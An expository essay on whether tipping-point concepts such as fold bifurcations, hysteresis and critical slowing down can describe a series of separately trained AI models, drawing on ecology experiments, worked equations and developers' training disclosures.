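# Stable states, restoring forces and hysteresis across separately trained AI models

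## The fold bifurcation and how successive AI models are made

A tipping point is a threshold at which a small change in outside conditions moves a system into a markedly different state, often one that is hard to leave. For example, a clear lake can turn murky, or grassland can turn to desert. Researchers use early-warning theory to try to detect such thresholds before a system reaches them. They mainly measure how long the system takes to settle after a small disturbance, because settling takes longer near many thresholds.

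The measurement assumes an object that lasts. Ecologists who sample a lake every day for a summer return to the same lake each time, and some of what the wind stirred up on Monday is still in the water on Tuesday. An ice sheet lasts in the same way over centuries. Successive AI models are not obviously a single lasting object. A model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A company may train a new model from random weights, so that none of them derive from the old model's weights. If the new model then scores above or below its predecessor, it is unclear what has recovered, or from what. Whether terms such as "stable state" and "hysteresis" apply to a series of models depends on their exact definitions and on how much each model takes over from the last.

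### A fold in one equation

The standard example has one state variable, x, the quantity whose present value, together with outside conditions, determines its next value. It has one control parameter, a, an outside condition that changes slowly while x responds. The rule is

dx/dt = a + x − x³

where dx/dt is the speed at which x changes. Griss Salas and King (2026), in *Data-driven discovery and control of multistable nonlinear systems and hysteresis*, use exactly this equation to test a method for reconstructing a system's behaviour from short recordings. Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions for Skilful Spatial and Temporal Tipping Point Early Warning Signals*, use the same cubic with a different scale and sign as a stand-in for parts of the climate.

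When a = 0, the right-hand side is zero at x = 1, x = 0 and x = −1, so x stays put at any of these values. At x = 1.1 the right-hand side is 1.1 − 1.331 = −0.231, so x falls. At x = 0.9 it is 0.9 − 0.729 = +0.171, so x rises. Because x returns to 1 from either side, 1 is a stable state, and the push that brings x back is the restoring force. By symmetry, −1 is also stable. The state at x = 0 is unstable because the push is away from it. At x = 0.1 the right-hand side is +0.099, so x moves further from 0. Clarke and colleagues describe this arrangement as a landscape in which the system runs downhill. The stable states are valley floors, and the unstable state is the ridge between them.

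How strongly the valley holds x is a matter of calculus. For a small displacement from a stable state x\*, the equation reduces to exponential decay at the rate 3x\*² − 1. This is the recovery rate, the speed at which a small disturbance shrinks. At a = 0 the upper stable state is 1 and the rate is 3 − 1 = 2. Lowering a moves the upper state down and the ridge up towards it:

| a | Upper stable state | Unstable state | Recovery rate | Time to halve a small disturbance |
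|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.35 |
| −0.30 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| −0.38 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 3.65 |

At a = −2/√27, about −0.385, the stable and unstable states meet at x ≈ 0.58 and both vanish. This is the fold bifurcation. A mirror-image fold occurs on the lower branch at a ≈ +0.385. As the system approaches the fold, its recovery rate falls towards zero, which is called critical slowing down.

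The recovery rate falls most steeply near the fold, where it shrinks in proportion to the square root of the remaining distance. At a = −0.30 the parameter has covered 78 per cent of the distance to the fold, but the recovery rate is still 43 per cent of its starting value. Someone who measured recovery only at a = 0 and a = −0.30 and drew a straight line through the two points would expect the threshold at about −0.52, well beyond the actual fold.

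The table also shows that a smaller sudden push can tip the system as a falls. At a = −0.30, a push of 0.4 leaves x at about 0.39, just above the ridge at 0.34, and x returns to the upper stable state. A push of 0.5 leaves x at 0.29, and it falls to the lower stable state near −1.13. At a = −0.38, a push of 0.11 is enough to send x to the lower state.

### The jump down and the jump back

If a starts at 0 with x = 1 and is slowly lowered, x falls gradually through 0.79 and 0.63. Just past a = −0.385, the upper stable state disappears and x drops to the lower one, at about −1.15. Raising a back to −0.38, or even to −0.30, does not return x to the upper state, because the lower state is still stable and x is already in it. When a is back at 0, x is −1 instead of 1. The lower state disappears only when a passes +0.385, and x then jumps to about +1.15. Lowering a to 0 again returns x to 1.

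This is hysteresis. The system has two stable states under the same conditions, so the jump down and the jump back happen at different values of the control parameter. For any a between −0.385 and +0.385, x depends on its history as well as on a.

The loop need not be symmetrical. Griss Salas and King also discuss a classic model of the spruce budworm, an insect that strips conifer forests, in which the control parameter is the number of insects the forest can support. In rescaled units, a low population becomes an outbreak when that capacity rises past about 9.93, and the outbreak ends only when capacity falls below about 6.45. In the Sahel, according to *Illusions of Criticality* (2024), the loss of vegetation beyond a critical point can set off a rapid and often irreversible shift to desert.

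Lag and path dependence resemble hysteresis but are weaker. Even a system with only one stable state will trace different curves as a parameter falls and rises if the parameter moves faster than the system can follow. This is lag, and the gap between the curves closes if the parameter is then held still. In the cubic, by contrast, x never moves from −1 to 1, however long a is held at 0. Path dependence is any lasting effect of history on an outcome, such as a country keeping an old railway gauge because the track is already there. Showing hysteresis would require evidence of two self-restoring states and of a parameter that switches the system between them when moved far enough and back.

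### Why slow recovery shows in the fluctuations

We can estimate how fast a lake recovers from its natural fluctuations, because weather, feeding and chance disturb it all the time and the recovery rate affects how far it strays. Suppose x receives a small random kick at every instant, of typical strength σ. Each kick decays at the recovery rate, λ, so when λ is small, the remains of many old kicks add up and x wanders further from its stable state. Clarke and colleagues give the resulting variance, the average squared distance from the stable state, as σ²/2λ. With the rates in the table and constant σ, the variance at a = −0.30 is 2.3 times its value at a = 0, and at a = −0.38 it is about 10.5 times.

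Successive readings also grow more alike. Over a time T, a displacement shrinks to a fraction e^(−λT) of its original size, and this fraction is also the correlation between two readings taken T apart. For readings one time unit apart, this correlation rises from 0.14 at a = 0 to 0.42 and then to 0.83. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) notes that ecologists sometimes describe the change as a rise in the system's "memory".

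Both formulas rest on conditions that matter a good deal when they are applied to something other than a lake. They assume that the kicks are constant in strength and small enough to leave x in its valley. If σ doubles, the variance quadruples even though λ has not changed. They also assume that the control parameter changes slowly compared with the system, so that x is always near its stable state. Clarke and colleagues express this as the ratio of the system's response time to the time over which conditions change, which has to be well below 1. For the Greenland ice sheet, which has a response time of 1,000 to 15,000 years in a climate changing over about 50 years, they roughly estimate a ratio between 20 and 300. The ice sheet therefore fails this condition under present warming, even though it is a single persisting object.

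They propose measuring variation across space instead of over time. If many patches of forest barely influence one another, they behave like many copies of one system, so the spread across them at a single moment can stand in for one patch's fluctuations over decades. In their simulations, this method worked under rapid forcing when the patches were weakly coupled, but the signal disappeared when coupling was strong. Small AI models resemble the forest patches more than the ice sheet because researchers can train hundreds of them separately.

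Early warning signals also depend on which variable is measured. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) takes the same two-valley landscape and gives the state inertia and friction, so that it has a velocity as well as a position. With heavy friction, the correlation between successive positions is close to 1 everywhere, so it has little room to rise. The correlation between successive velocities settles at a value that depends on the friction near the fold, and does not indicate slowing.

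### Sudden change without a fold

An abrupt change is not enough to show that a system has a fold. Consider dx/dt = tanh(50a) − x, where tanh is a smooth S-shaped curve running from −1 to +1. As a increases from −0.04 to +0.04, the stable state rises from −0.96 to +0.96, which looks like a tipping point on a chart with coarse steps in a. But the system has only one stable state at each value of a, its recovery rate is always 1, and reversing a returns the state along the same curve.

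Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, sort the ecological literature by whether a rapid shift, a bifurcation and critical slowing down occur together, and find examples of many combinations. A large outside shock, an unlucky run of internal noise, or the end of a long transient phase that observers had mistaken for a stable state can move a system abruptly without a bifurcation. Some bifurcations occur without slowing. In one model of prey under predation, the prey population fluctuates less as predation nears the level that wipes it out, whereas the textbook signal is larger fluctuations. False alarms also occur, as in a grazing model with no threshold, where variance and correlation both rise as the population declines smoothly, then subside.

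The convincing demonstrations therefore rely on more than a jump and a rising curve. Boettiger and colleagues highlight laboratory yeast, cultures of cyanobacteria, and a whole lake to which researchers added a predator while a neighbouring lake served as a control. In each case, the biology gave the investigators independent grounds to expect a fold. They also controlled the conditions and could repeat the laboratory experiments. A record of AI benchmark scores with one steep segment lacks the independent grounds, the controlled conditions and the repeated runs.

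### How a company makes a model

A large model starts as an architecture, a fixed pattern of connections, whose weights a program sets to random numbers. A number called the seed determines these and other random choices, such as the order of the training data. Training from these random weights, rather than from an earlier model's weights, is called training from scratch.

Pretraining comes next and usually uses most of the data. The network receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a fragment of a word). An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable, and repeats this across the whole dataset. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the model's training data included more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images.

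The pretrained network continues text well but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore train the same weights further on a smaller, more targeted dataset, a stage called fine-tuning or post-training. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists data for this stage that include examples of instructions, records of which answers people preferred, and data for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, a grader scores them, and the algorithm makes the kinds of attempts that score better more likely. OpenAI uses this method to train its reasoning models to produce a long chain of thought before they answer.

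A model's weights don't change after training unless someone trains them again. Customers use the weights together with scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools, memory, instructions and repeated attempts, and any safeguards the company adds at release. These outer layers can change a product without changing the weights. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which its *System Card* (2026) describes as two configurations of the same model, with additional safeguards in Fable that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

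Conversely, one name sometimes covers several versions. In its documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it is "continually iterating" on its models and takes its comparison scores from recent snapshots, so they may differ from figures it published earlier. In August 2026, OpenAI issued a new document for updates to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, which kept their names.

### What "new generation" covers

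Here, a generation is one model in a series, whether or not it inherits anything from the one before. The EU's AI Act has made such inheritance somewhat easier to trace. Article 53(1)(d) requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on an official template (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*). The template has a line for "model dependencies", where a provider can state whether the model derives from an earlier one.

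Some developers present their models as new. OpenAI declares that GPT-6 Astra, placed on the European market on 3 September 2026, is "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), which covers a model that reached the market in April, and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) make the same declaration. Google uses the same words for Gemini 3 Pro. The obvious reading is that each model was pretrained from scratch, though neither company says that the weights began as random numbers. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists only "Not applicable" under dependencies for Claude Opus 5.

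Some models build on an existing one. Google says that every later member of the Gemini 3 Pro family is based on Gemini 3 Pro, including Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) introduces that model as the "next generation" of the series, while Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) calls its subject the "next iteration". Google DeepMind (2026) also describes Gemini Robotics-ER 2, a model for robots, as based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, and therefore indirectly on Gemini 3 Pro, even though its name has a new whole number. "Based on" could mean further training of the old weights, which is probably what happened in at least some of these cases, but it could also mean training a smaller network to imitate a larger one's answers.

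Version numbers are a poor guide to whether a model was built from an earlier one. The steps from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 and from Gemini 3 to Gemini 3.5 both changed only the decimal, but Gemini 3.5 is based on Gemini 3, while OpenAI declares that GPT-5.5 is not a modification of an earlier model. Version numbers can also change quickly. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a dated list of its releases, has entries for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.6 Flash, 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash between 19 May and 2 September 2026. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, an index that grades training summaries, lists 3.6 and 3.7 among 46 models for which its researchers could find no summary, so outsiders cannot look up the declared ancestry of either model in one. The index gives GPT-6 Astra's summary a C+ for transparency.

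Developers can train a model's weights from scratch and still use data generated by earlier models. OpenAI generated some of GPT-6 Astra's training data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Anthropic used synthetic data from models it has never released, and says it may add data from its employees' use of internal versions. Such data is one form of carry-over, which is anything that passes from one generation to the next, including weights, code, know-how, hardware and money. Carry-over can exist without a rule by which one generation's state determines the next one's, in the way the cubic determines x.

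This mixture makes correlation between successive models an unreliable sign of a nearby fold. Suppose an analyst takes capability scores for a company's last dozen models, subtracts the trend, and finds that neighbouring models deviate in the same direction. In a lake, such correlation would suggest slow recovery. In a series where several neighbours derive from the same pretrained weights, it is expected anyway, because a lucky or unlucky pretraining run affects every model built on it. The correlation would then rise if the company pretrained less often and fall if it pretrained more often, even with no fold nearby.

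## What could serve as the state when each model is trained afresh

A state variable's level in one model must influence its level in the next, and similar scores in neighbouring models do not establish that influence. The natural step for a series of models is one generation, whereas a lake can be followed from day to day. A weak model counts as a disturbance to the series only if its successor would have turned out differently without it.

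### The generation map

Let x(n) be some quantity measured in generation n, and let u be the control parameter, for example the computing power that a developer spends on each model. If x is a state variable, there is a rule f such that

x(n+1) = f(x(n), u)

Mathematicians call such a rule a map. A stable state is a value x\* that the map leaves unchanged and that attracts nearby values. If one generation's value differs from x\* by a small amount d, the next generation's differs by about c × d, where c is the slope of f at x\*, meaning the change in f per unit change in x(n) while u stays fixed. After n generations the difference is about c^n × d. With c = 0.5, a shortfall of 8 points becomes 4, then 2, then 1. With c = 0.9, the shortfall takes between six and seven generations to halve.

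If nothing passes from one generation to the next, x(n) drops out of the rule and f depends on u alone, so c is zero. The disturbance is gone after one generation at every value of u, so recovery cannot slow down. Hysteresis is also impossible, because a developer who raises u from 3 to 5 and then lowers it back to 3 gets the same kind of model that 3 always gives, apart from variation due to the random seed. Capability may still jump at some level of u, but it drops back at the same level when u is lowered.

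If each generation is subject to an independent random disturbance of variance σ², the variance of deviations from the stable state settles at σ²/(1 − c²), and the correlation between neighbouring generations is c. When c is zero, the variance is σ². A growing spread of scores would then mean that training had become less repeatable, and would carry no information about a threshold.

A little carry-over does not produce a fold either, because it gives f too shallow a slope. The lecture notes *Maps and their bifurcation* show the slope a fold needs on a graph of x(n+1) against x(n). Stable and unstable states lie where the curve of f crosses the diagonal x(n+1) = x(n). At a fold, two crossings merge and the curve only touches the diagonal, so its slope there must be 1, like the diagonal's. The notes also cover a slope of −1, where a steady value gives way to alternation between two values.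 A developer who spent heavily after each weak model and little after each strong one could produce a negative slope.

The following rule has the ingredients of a fold. Its numbers are illustrative and come from no data:

f = u + k/(1 + exp(−8(x − 0.5)))

The second term is the previous generation's contribution. It is close to zero after a weak model and close to k after a strong one, and it rises most steeply at x = 0.5, where its slope is 2k. A hysteresis loop requires a slope above 1, so k must exceed 0.5. At k = 0.4, the slope c peaks at 0.8. The settled value of x changes 1/(1 − c) times as fast as u, so it rises up to five times as fast, but it follows the same path back when u falls.

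At k = 0.8 the slope equals 1 at x = 0.322 and x = 0.678, and the matching values of u are 0.167 and 0.033. Between them the map has two stable states:

| u | Lower state | Slope at the lower state | Generations to halve a small disturbance | Upper state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.3 | none |
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0.86 |
| 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 1.5 | 0.92 |
| 0.166 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 7.7 | 0.94 |
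| 0.17 | none | – | – | 0.95 |

A series that starts in the lower state leaves it when u rises above 0.167. If u then falls, the series stays in the upper state until u drops below 0.033. The jump can take many generations. With u held at 0.17, a series starting from 0.322 takes 20 generations to pass 0.8, and with u at 0.2 it takes seven.

In *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability*, Ghadami, Gourgou and Epureanu (2018) implemented such a map with living yeast. They grew the yeast in sugar solution and moved a small fraction of it to fresh medium every 23 hours. The cells break down the sugar cooperatively, so a sparse population starves in conditions where a dense one would grow. The population was stable at a dilution factor of 1,400 and died out at 1,600. They started cultures below the stable density at factors of 1,200 and 1,300 and found that the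 return to that density was slower at 1,300. They then extrapolated the recovery rates to forecast a collapse at a factor of 1,582.

When yeast is diluted by a factor of 1,200 each day, less than a thousandth of it passes to the next day, yet the population's density persists because the day's growth depends on how many cells arrive. The slope therefore can't be judged from how much material is handed on. A large handover can also have little effect. *Beyond Sunk Costs* (2025) describes language models enlarged from an older model's trained weights and then trained further. Most finished about level with models trained from scratch, or slightly ahead, when the combined computing budget was the same, but the enlarged models were clearly better when only the additional budget was the same. So the slope also depends on whether u includes the old model's training or only the new one's.

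### Weights and behaviour

Within one training run, the weights fit the definition of a state almost perfectly, because the optimisation algorithm computes the next weights from the current ones, the next batch of data and a few settings. Common algorithms also keep running averages of recent adjustments, which are part of the state too. Adding noise to the weights or training for a while on damaged data is a disturbance, and further training supplies the restoring force.

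That force pulls the network towards good performance, but not necessarily towards its old weights. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) use the fact that reordering the hidden units in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the network's output. A network has an enormous number of equivalent weight settings, so it can fully recover its performance even if its weights end up far from where they were.

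Starting from old weights can also do lasting harm. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019) reports that networks given a dataset in two halves, one after the other, did worse on new examples than networks that started from random weights with all the data available. Logistic regression, a simpler method whose error surface is a single valley, was affected little. The result gave practitioners a reason to discard old weights, but it doesn't apply everywhere, and developers of language models now routinely continue from pretrained weights in post-training.

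By definition, a model trained from scratch inherits no weights from the previous generation. Zhu and colleagues treat two models as independent if their random starting weights were independent, even if both saw the same data or one learned from the other's outputs. Their tests identified all 69 related pairs among 210 pairs of open models. The tests also matched the layers of Llama 3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, to the layers of the larger Llama 3.1-8B they derive from. Auditors with access to the weights can therefore check for this kind of carry-over.

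Some developers deliberately carry trained weights over from one model to the next. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) documents a family that grew from 2 billion weights to 5, 9 and then 120 billion. Only the smallest model started from scratch, and each of the others grew from its predecessor's trained weights. Weights can serve as the state for that family, but they are awkward to track because each model has more of them than the last.

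One model's behaviour, such as the share of harmful requests it refuses, is easier to compare, but it determines little by itself. Between training runs the weights are fixed, and the reply to a new user depends on those weights and the new prompt. Within a conversation, earlier text also affects the reply because it is part of the input. A misleading prompt can distort one reply, and starting a new conversation removes the effect, but this isn't recovery in the technical sense because the model never changed. During further training, behaviour gives only a partial view of the weights, so two models with the same refusal rate can respond differently to the same fine-tuning data.

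Detailed behaviour can also fail to carry over between models that share nearly everything else, even when their average accuracy holds steady. In *The Frontier Must Grow*, Martin Schröder (2026) taught a model with 4 billion weights to predict what short computer programs would print. In each round he trained a fresh adapter, a small set of added weights, from the same base model on all the earlier data plus a new batch. On the main exam, the third-round adapters got more questions right than their predecessors, but they got wrong between 14 and 30 per cent of the questions their predecessors had got right. Retraining on the same data with a different random seed also changed which questions were answered correctly, while average accuracy stayed about the same.

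### Capability scores and success rates

A capability score averages over many answers, which removes most of that churn. Plotted across a series of models, it resembles an ecologist's annual counts. The obvious disturbance is a failed training run, and the restoring forces might be a second attempt, a larger budget or copying a rival's methods. Because capability has been rising, recovery means returning to the trend rather than to the earlier score. If a company scraps a poor run and releases only the retry, the released models will show no dip to measure.

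A model's score can affect the next model only through what people do in response. When two successive models both score low, a common cause such as a mediocre dataset may have lowered both scores. Suppose that cause carries over from one generation to the next with slope c and contributes variance V to the scores, while luck in individual training runs adds variance W. The correlation between successive scores is then cV/(V + W). If c is 0.9 and the two variances are equal, the correlation is 0.45. An analyst who mistook this correlation for the slope would think that a disturbance halves within one generation, when it actually takes six or seven.

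Averaging over more questions does not help if the score is the wrong variable. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, simulated a predator that eats only the adults of its prey. They raised the predator's death rate until its population collapsed at a fold. Before the collapse, only the juvenile prey fluctuated more, and only when random variation affected them directly and was not shared with the predators or adult prey. At this fold, the recovery rate falls to zero only for disturbances in one particular mixture of the three populations, which consists almost entirely of juveniles. Likewise, slow recovery in a developer's supply of data or skilled staff might not show up in its benchmark scores.

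Success rates come from a different procedure, in which a researcher trains, say, 100 networks with different seeds at the same setting and counts how many learn the task. If 37 do, the share is 0.37, which describes the recipe and the length of training rather than any single network. Repeating the experiment should give roughly the same share, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, whatever the first result was. The share therefore has no memory and no restoring force. But if the runs fall into two clear groups, it estimates how often a random start leads to each outcome, much as scattering marbles over a landscape shows the relative size of its valleys.

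A success rate could become a state if developers carried the results of one round of training into the next, for example by starting the next round from copies of the networks that had succeeded. The networks would then hold the memory, and the success rate would summarize them.

### The stock that developers carry forward

Training from scratch discards the old weights, but other things carry over, such as data, know-how and hardware. The current level of each partly determines the next, since next year's data centres are mostly this year's plus additions. A disturbance might be the departure of a research team, the loss of a data licence or a ban on chip purchases. Hiring, new contracts and investment would counteract such disturbances.

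Schröder's experiment contains a small stock of this kind. He writes that "the state that persists is the dataset". The pool of training programs grew from 300 to 900 to 2,100 over three rounds. Accuracy on a fresh exam was 8.3 per cent for the base model and 8.7, 13.8 and 16.7 per cent after the successive rounds. A single adapter trained on 2,100 programs that the base model had proposed reached 14.6 per cent, and the difference from 16.7 was inconclusive. The stock therefore mattered, but the experiment did not establish that better models built a better stock.

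The size of that pool has a slope of exactly 1 but no tipping point. The schedule set in advance how many programs each round would add (300, then 600, then 1,200), whatever the size of the pool. If an accident destroyed 100 programs, every later pool would be 100 short, because nothing pushes the pool towards any particular size. This is path dependence, since a past event permanently changes the pool's size, but there are no stable states to switch between.

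Wear and obsolescence supply a restoring force. If a fraction δ of a hardware stock K goes out of use each generation and investment I is constant, then K(n+1) = (1 − δ)K(n) + I. The slope is 1 − δ, and the stock settles at I/δ. If investment instead depends on what the stock has achieved, so that richer developers attract more money, the slope becomes 1 − δ plus the extra investment that each extra unit of stock attracts. It reaches 1 when that extra investment equals δ. With δ = 0.3, an additional billion dollars of hardware would have to attract 300 million dollars of additional investment every generation. Durable stocks need some feedback to reach a fold, but less than stocks that wear out quickly.

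### When individuals die and the population persists

Ecologists have long had to define stability for groups whose members die and are replaced. A lake's fish population, for example, can return to its old size even though every fish in it eventually dies. Connell and Sousa proposed in 1983 that a community should count as stable only if it maintains itself through at least one complete turnover, in which all the original individuals are replaced. Before then, a community may appear stable only because its original members, such as old trees, are still alive.

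Schröder, Persson and De Roos (2005), in *Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states*, checked 35 experiments to see whether investigators had watched each system, without interfering, for at least the lifespan of its longest-lived species. Fourteen experiments were unsuitable as tests, mostly because they were too short. Thirteen found alternative stable states and eight found none. Capon et al. (2015) report a similar problem in lakes and rivers, where most studies that used the vocabulary of multiple stable states lacked convincing evidence or suitable data.

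In AI, one full turnover takes as long as the longest-lived component lasts. Google DeepMind's four Gemini Flash releases from 3.5 to 3.8 do not amount to one turnover if they are all built on the pretrained weights of Gemini 3 Pro. Models that are each trained from scratch may still share a data centre and a research team, so continued strength over three such models could reflect assets that have not yet worn out.

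The state also has to maintain itself. Schröder and colleagues argue that investigators who keep a predator out of a community have not shown that the community is stable without it, because the predator might return once they stop. Likewise, a developer's lag is not a stable state if it lasts only as long as a government denies the developer chips. To test for a second stable state, someone would have to lift the restriction and see whether the lag remained.

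### Four experimental tests

Schröder and colleagues accept four kinds of experiment as conclusive tests for alternative stable states. They do not accept an abrupt shift or a two-humped distribution as proof. The last column shows how many positive, negative and unsuitable experiments they found.

| Test | Procedure | Version for AI models | Results in ecology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuity | Move a parameter slowly up and down in one system | Keep training one network, or one chain of generations, while a penalty rises and falls | 1, 0, 1 |
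| Non-recovery | Disturb the system, then leave it alone | Damage a network or a data stock, then resume the normal recipe | 3, 5, 7 |
| Divergence | Start copies in different states under the same conditions | Start chains with rich and poor stocks and give them equal budgets | 6, 2, 5 |
| Random divergence | Treat replicates identically and see whether they separate | Change only the seed | 3, 1, 1 |

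Much of the evidence from AI cannot be used for the discontinuity test. Schröder and colleagues note that varying the parameter across separate experimental units cannot reveal this kind of discontinuity, and researchers who plot capability against training compute usually train a separate model for each point. Such a plot can show a steep rise in capability, but it cannot test for hysteresis, however many models are added, because no single model has been through both an increase and a decrease in the parameter. The parameter must also change slowly enough for the system to settle at each step. Only one experiment in the review, on baker's yeast, carried out the test conclusively.

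*The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) reports hysteresis in models trained with direct preference optimisation, which fine-tunes a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The experiment varied β, a setting that controls how closely training holds the model to its starting behaviour. One group of models trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01, and another trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01. Over five seeds, the first group finished with a logic score of +0.29 and the second with −0.12. But β moved in only one direction, so the result is evidence of path dependence and not necessarily of hysteresis. The second group also trained for twice as long. A third group with 400 steps at 0.01 would separate the effect of the earlier β from that of the longer training.

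Testing whether a network fails to recover takes little compute. In *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025), image classifiers first trained on deficient data were still less accurate after 160 further passes through the full, clean dataset. In the experiment that started with only 1,000 images, a longer deficient start reduced accuracy more. The gap could mark a second stable state or a very slow return to the first. Telling them apart would require training until accuracy stopped changing.

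Divergence tests suit chains of small models, where each generation passes data to the next. They work only under conditions where two stable states exist. In the worked example with k = 0.8, chains that start at 0.4 and 0.6 end at 0.14 and 0.86 when u is 0.1. When u is 0.2, both end at 0.98, and a researcher who tried only that budget would wrongly conclude that the starting point never matters. Random divergence is even easier to test, since it needs only repeated runs, but it provides little evidence about the mechanism. Each outcome also has to last, because a network that has failed so far may just be slow to learn.

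Positive results from small models would need careful interpretation. In the review, ten of the 12 conclusive laboratory experiments found alternative stable states, compared with three of the nine conclusive field experiments. Schröder and colleagues could not say whether field conditions prevent such states or only make them harder to detect.

### Model, model with scaffolding, or development process

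These tests require separating the system from its conditions. Schröder and colleagues define the environment as whatever influences the system without being influenced by it. A factor that responds to the system is part of it, unless the factor changes very slowly compared with the state variable, in which case an investigator can treat it as constant.

The model alone is the best system to experiment on. Researchers can copy its weights exactly, disturb one copy and keep another as a control, which ecologists can't do with a lake. They also know the update rule and choose the data. For a training run of a few days, they can reasonably treat the budget, code and staff as fixed. But the system lasts only until training ends, when the weights stop changing. If the next model starts from random weights, researchers can't infer anything about the series from hysteresis in the old model, however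 well they have demonstrated it.

If the state includes the scaffolding, it can change without any training. A model may write notes to a file and read them the next day, and a false note is a disturbance that later work may correct or build on. The model with its scaffolding is also the system people use. The notes can outlast the model if a developer replaces the model but keeps the memory. The main objection is that persistence is then a design choice. An operator can reset the state at once by deleting the file, and thousands of users may have separate memories attached to identical weights. Results for one arrangement of tools and memory may not hold for another.

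Only the development process clearly persists when every model is trained from scratch. It also contains the feedback loop that a fold would need, because capable models bring in money or help with research, which improves the next model. If the development process is the state, the rule about coupled factors places training compute inside the system, since a successful model changes how much compute the developer can buy. That leaves fewer control parameters, such as export rules or the supply of electricity, and some of those may also respond to AI progress.

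The objections to studying the whole process are mainly practical. There are only a handful of leading developers, they copy one another and compete for the same chips, and nobody can rerun a developer's history with a different random seed. Warning signals also depend on how a system tips, and the review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* says the mechanism must be identified before they are used. For a company or an industry, that mechanism is largely conjecture.

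Conditions may also change too fast for the process to settle. Schröder and colleagues call systems "permanently transient" if their conditions shift within a single turnover, meaning that they never reach their stable states, however many there are. If the worked example starts in the lower state at u = 0, with k = 0.8, and u rises by 0.05 every generation, the jump appears late. The fold is at u = 0.167, but x has reached only 0.26 when u is 0.20 and is still just below 0.5 when u is 0.30. Estimating the threshold from the midpoint of the rise would give nearly twice its true value.

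## Experiments that train many models from scratch at each setting

Researchers who raise a control parameter step by step can either keep the network's weights between steps and continue training, or restart from random weights at each step. Ersoy and Wiesner (2025), in *Geometry of Learning*, did both with the same kind of small network and got different thresholds.

The control parameter was β, the strength of a penalty on large weights. Training minimised the error on the data plus β times the sum of the squared weights. If β is high enough, this total is lowest when all the weights are close to zero and the network ignores its input. The networks had one or two hidden layers (layers between input and output) of 15 units each. In the simplest task, they predicted one number from two others that were correlated with it at 0.999.

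In networks with two hidden layers, the error jumped at a critical β to a level at which the network was useless. The jump came at a higher β when each network started from the previous one's weights than when each started from scratch. Near the threshold, some of the networks trained from scratch learned the task while others collapsed at the same β. The paper contains two mistakes that could mislead readers. One sentence in the appendix says the networks trained from scratch jumped at the higher β, but the explanation that follows says the networks with inherited weights did. The abstract says networks with one hidden layer jump and deeper ones change smoothly, but the experiments show the opposite, which agrees with the theory they build on and with the group's later papers.

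Ersoy and Wiesner call the difference between the two sweeps hysteresis, but they only raised β and never lowered it. The preference-training experiment also changed its setting in only one direction, downward. Comparing Ersoy and Wiesner's two sweeps does show that different starting weights can lead to different outcomes under the same penalty and data. That is a divergence test in the sense of Schröder and colleagues, provided that the collapsed networks would have stayed collapsed under longer training.

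### Why deeper networks jump

*Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (Ziyin and Ueda, 2022) studied linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies and adds, and proved that how the best solution changes with the penalty depends on the number of hidden layers. With no hidden layers, there is no threshold. With one, the solution shrinks continuously to zero, and with two or more, it drops to zero abruptly.

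A network with a single weight per layer is enough to see the reason. Suppose the right answer is 0.8 times the input and every layer has the same weight, w. Two hidden layers mean three weights in a row, so the network multiplies its input by w³. Gradient descent, the standard method of following the slope of the loss downhill, changes each weight at the rate

dw/dt = w²(0.8 − w³) − βw

The first term is the pull of the data. It contains w² because a change in one weight is multiplied by the other two before it reaches the output. The second term is the penalty's pull towards zero.

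When w is small, w² is much smaller than w, so the penalty dominates however weak it is. Zero is therefore a stable state at every positive β. When β is below about 0.351, there is also a useful stable state, separated from zero by a ridge. At β = 0.2 the useful state is at w = 0.82 and the ridge is at 0.26. At β = 0.3 they are at 0.73 and 0.41, and at β = 0.351 they meet near w = 0.58 and vanish. This is a fold like the one in the cubic equation. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, derive it for linear networks with three or more layers of weights.

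With one hidden layer, the network multiplies by w², and the rule becomes dw/dt = w(0.8 − w²) − βw. Near zero, both pulls are proportional to w, so the data's pull is stronger whenever β is below 0.8. As β rises, the useful state falls continuously, reaching zero at β = 0.8. Its recovery rate, 2(0.8 − β), also falls to zero there. A researcher timing this network's recovery would therefore see critical slowing down before a threshold that has no hysteresis.

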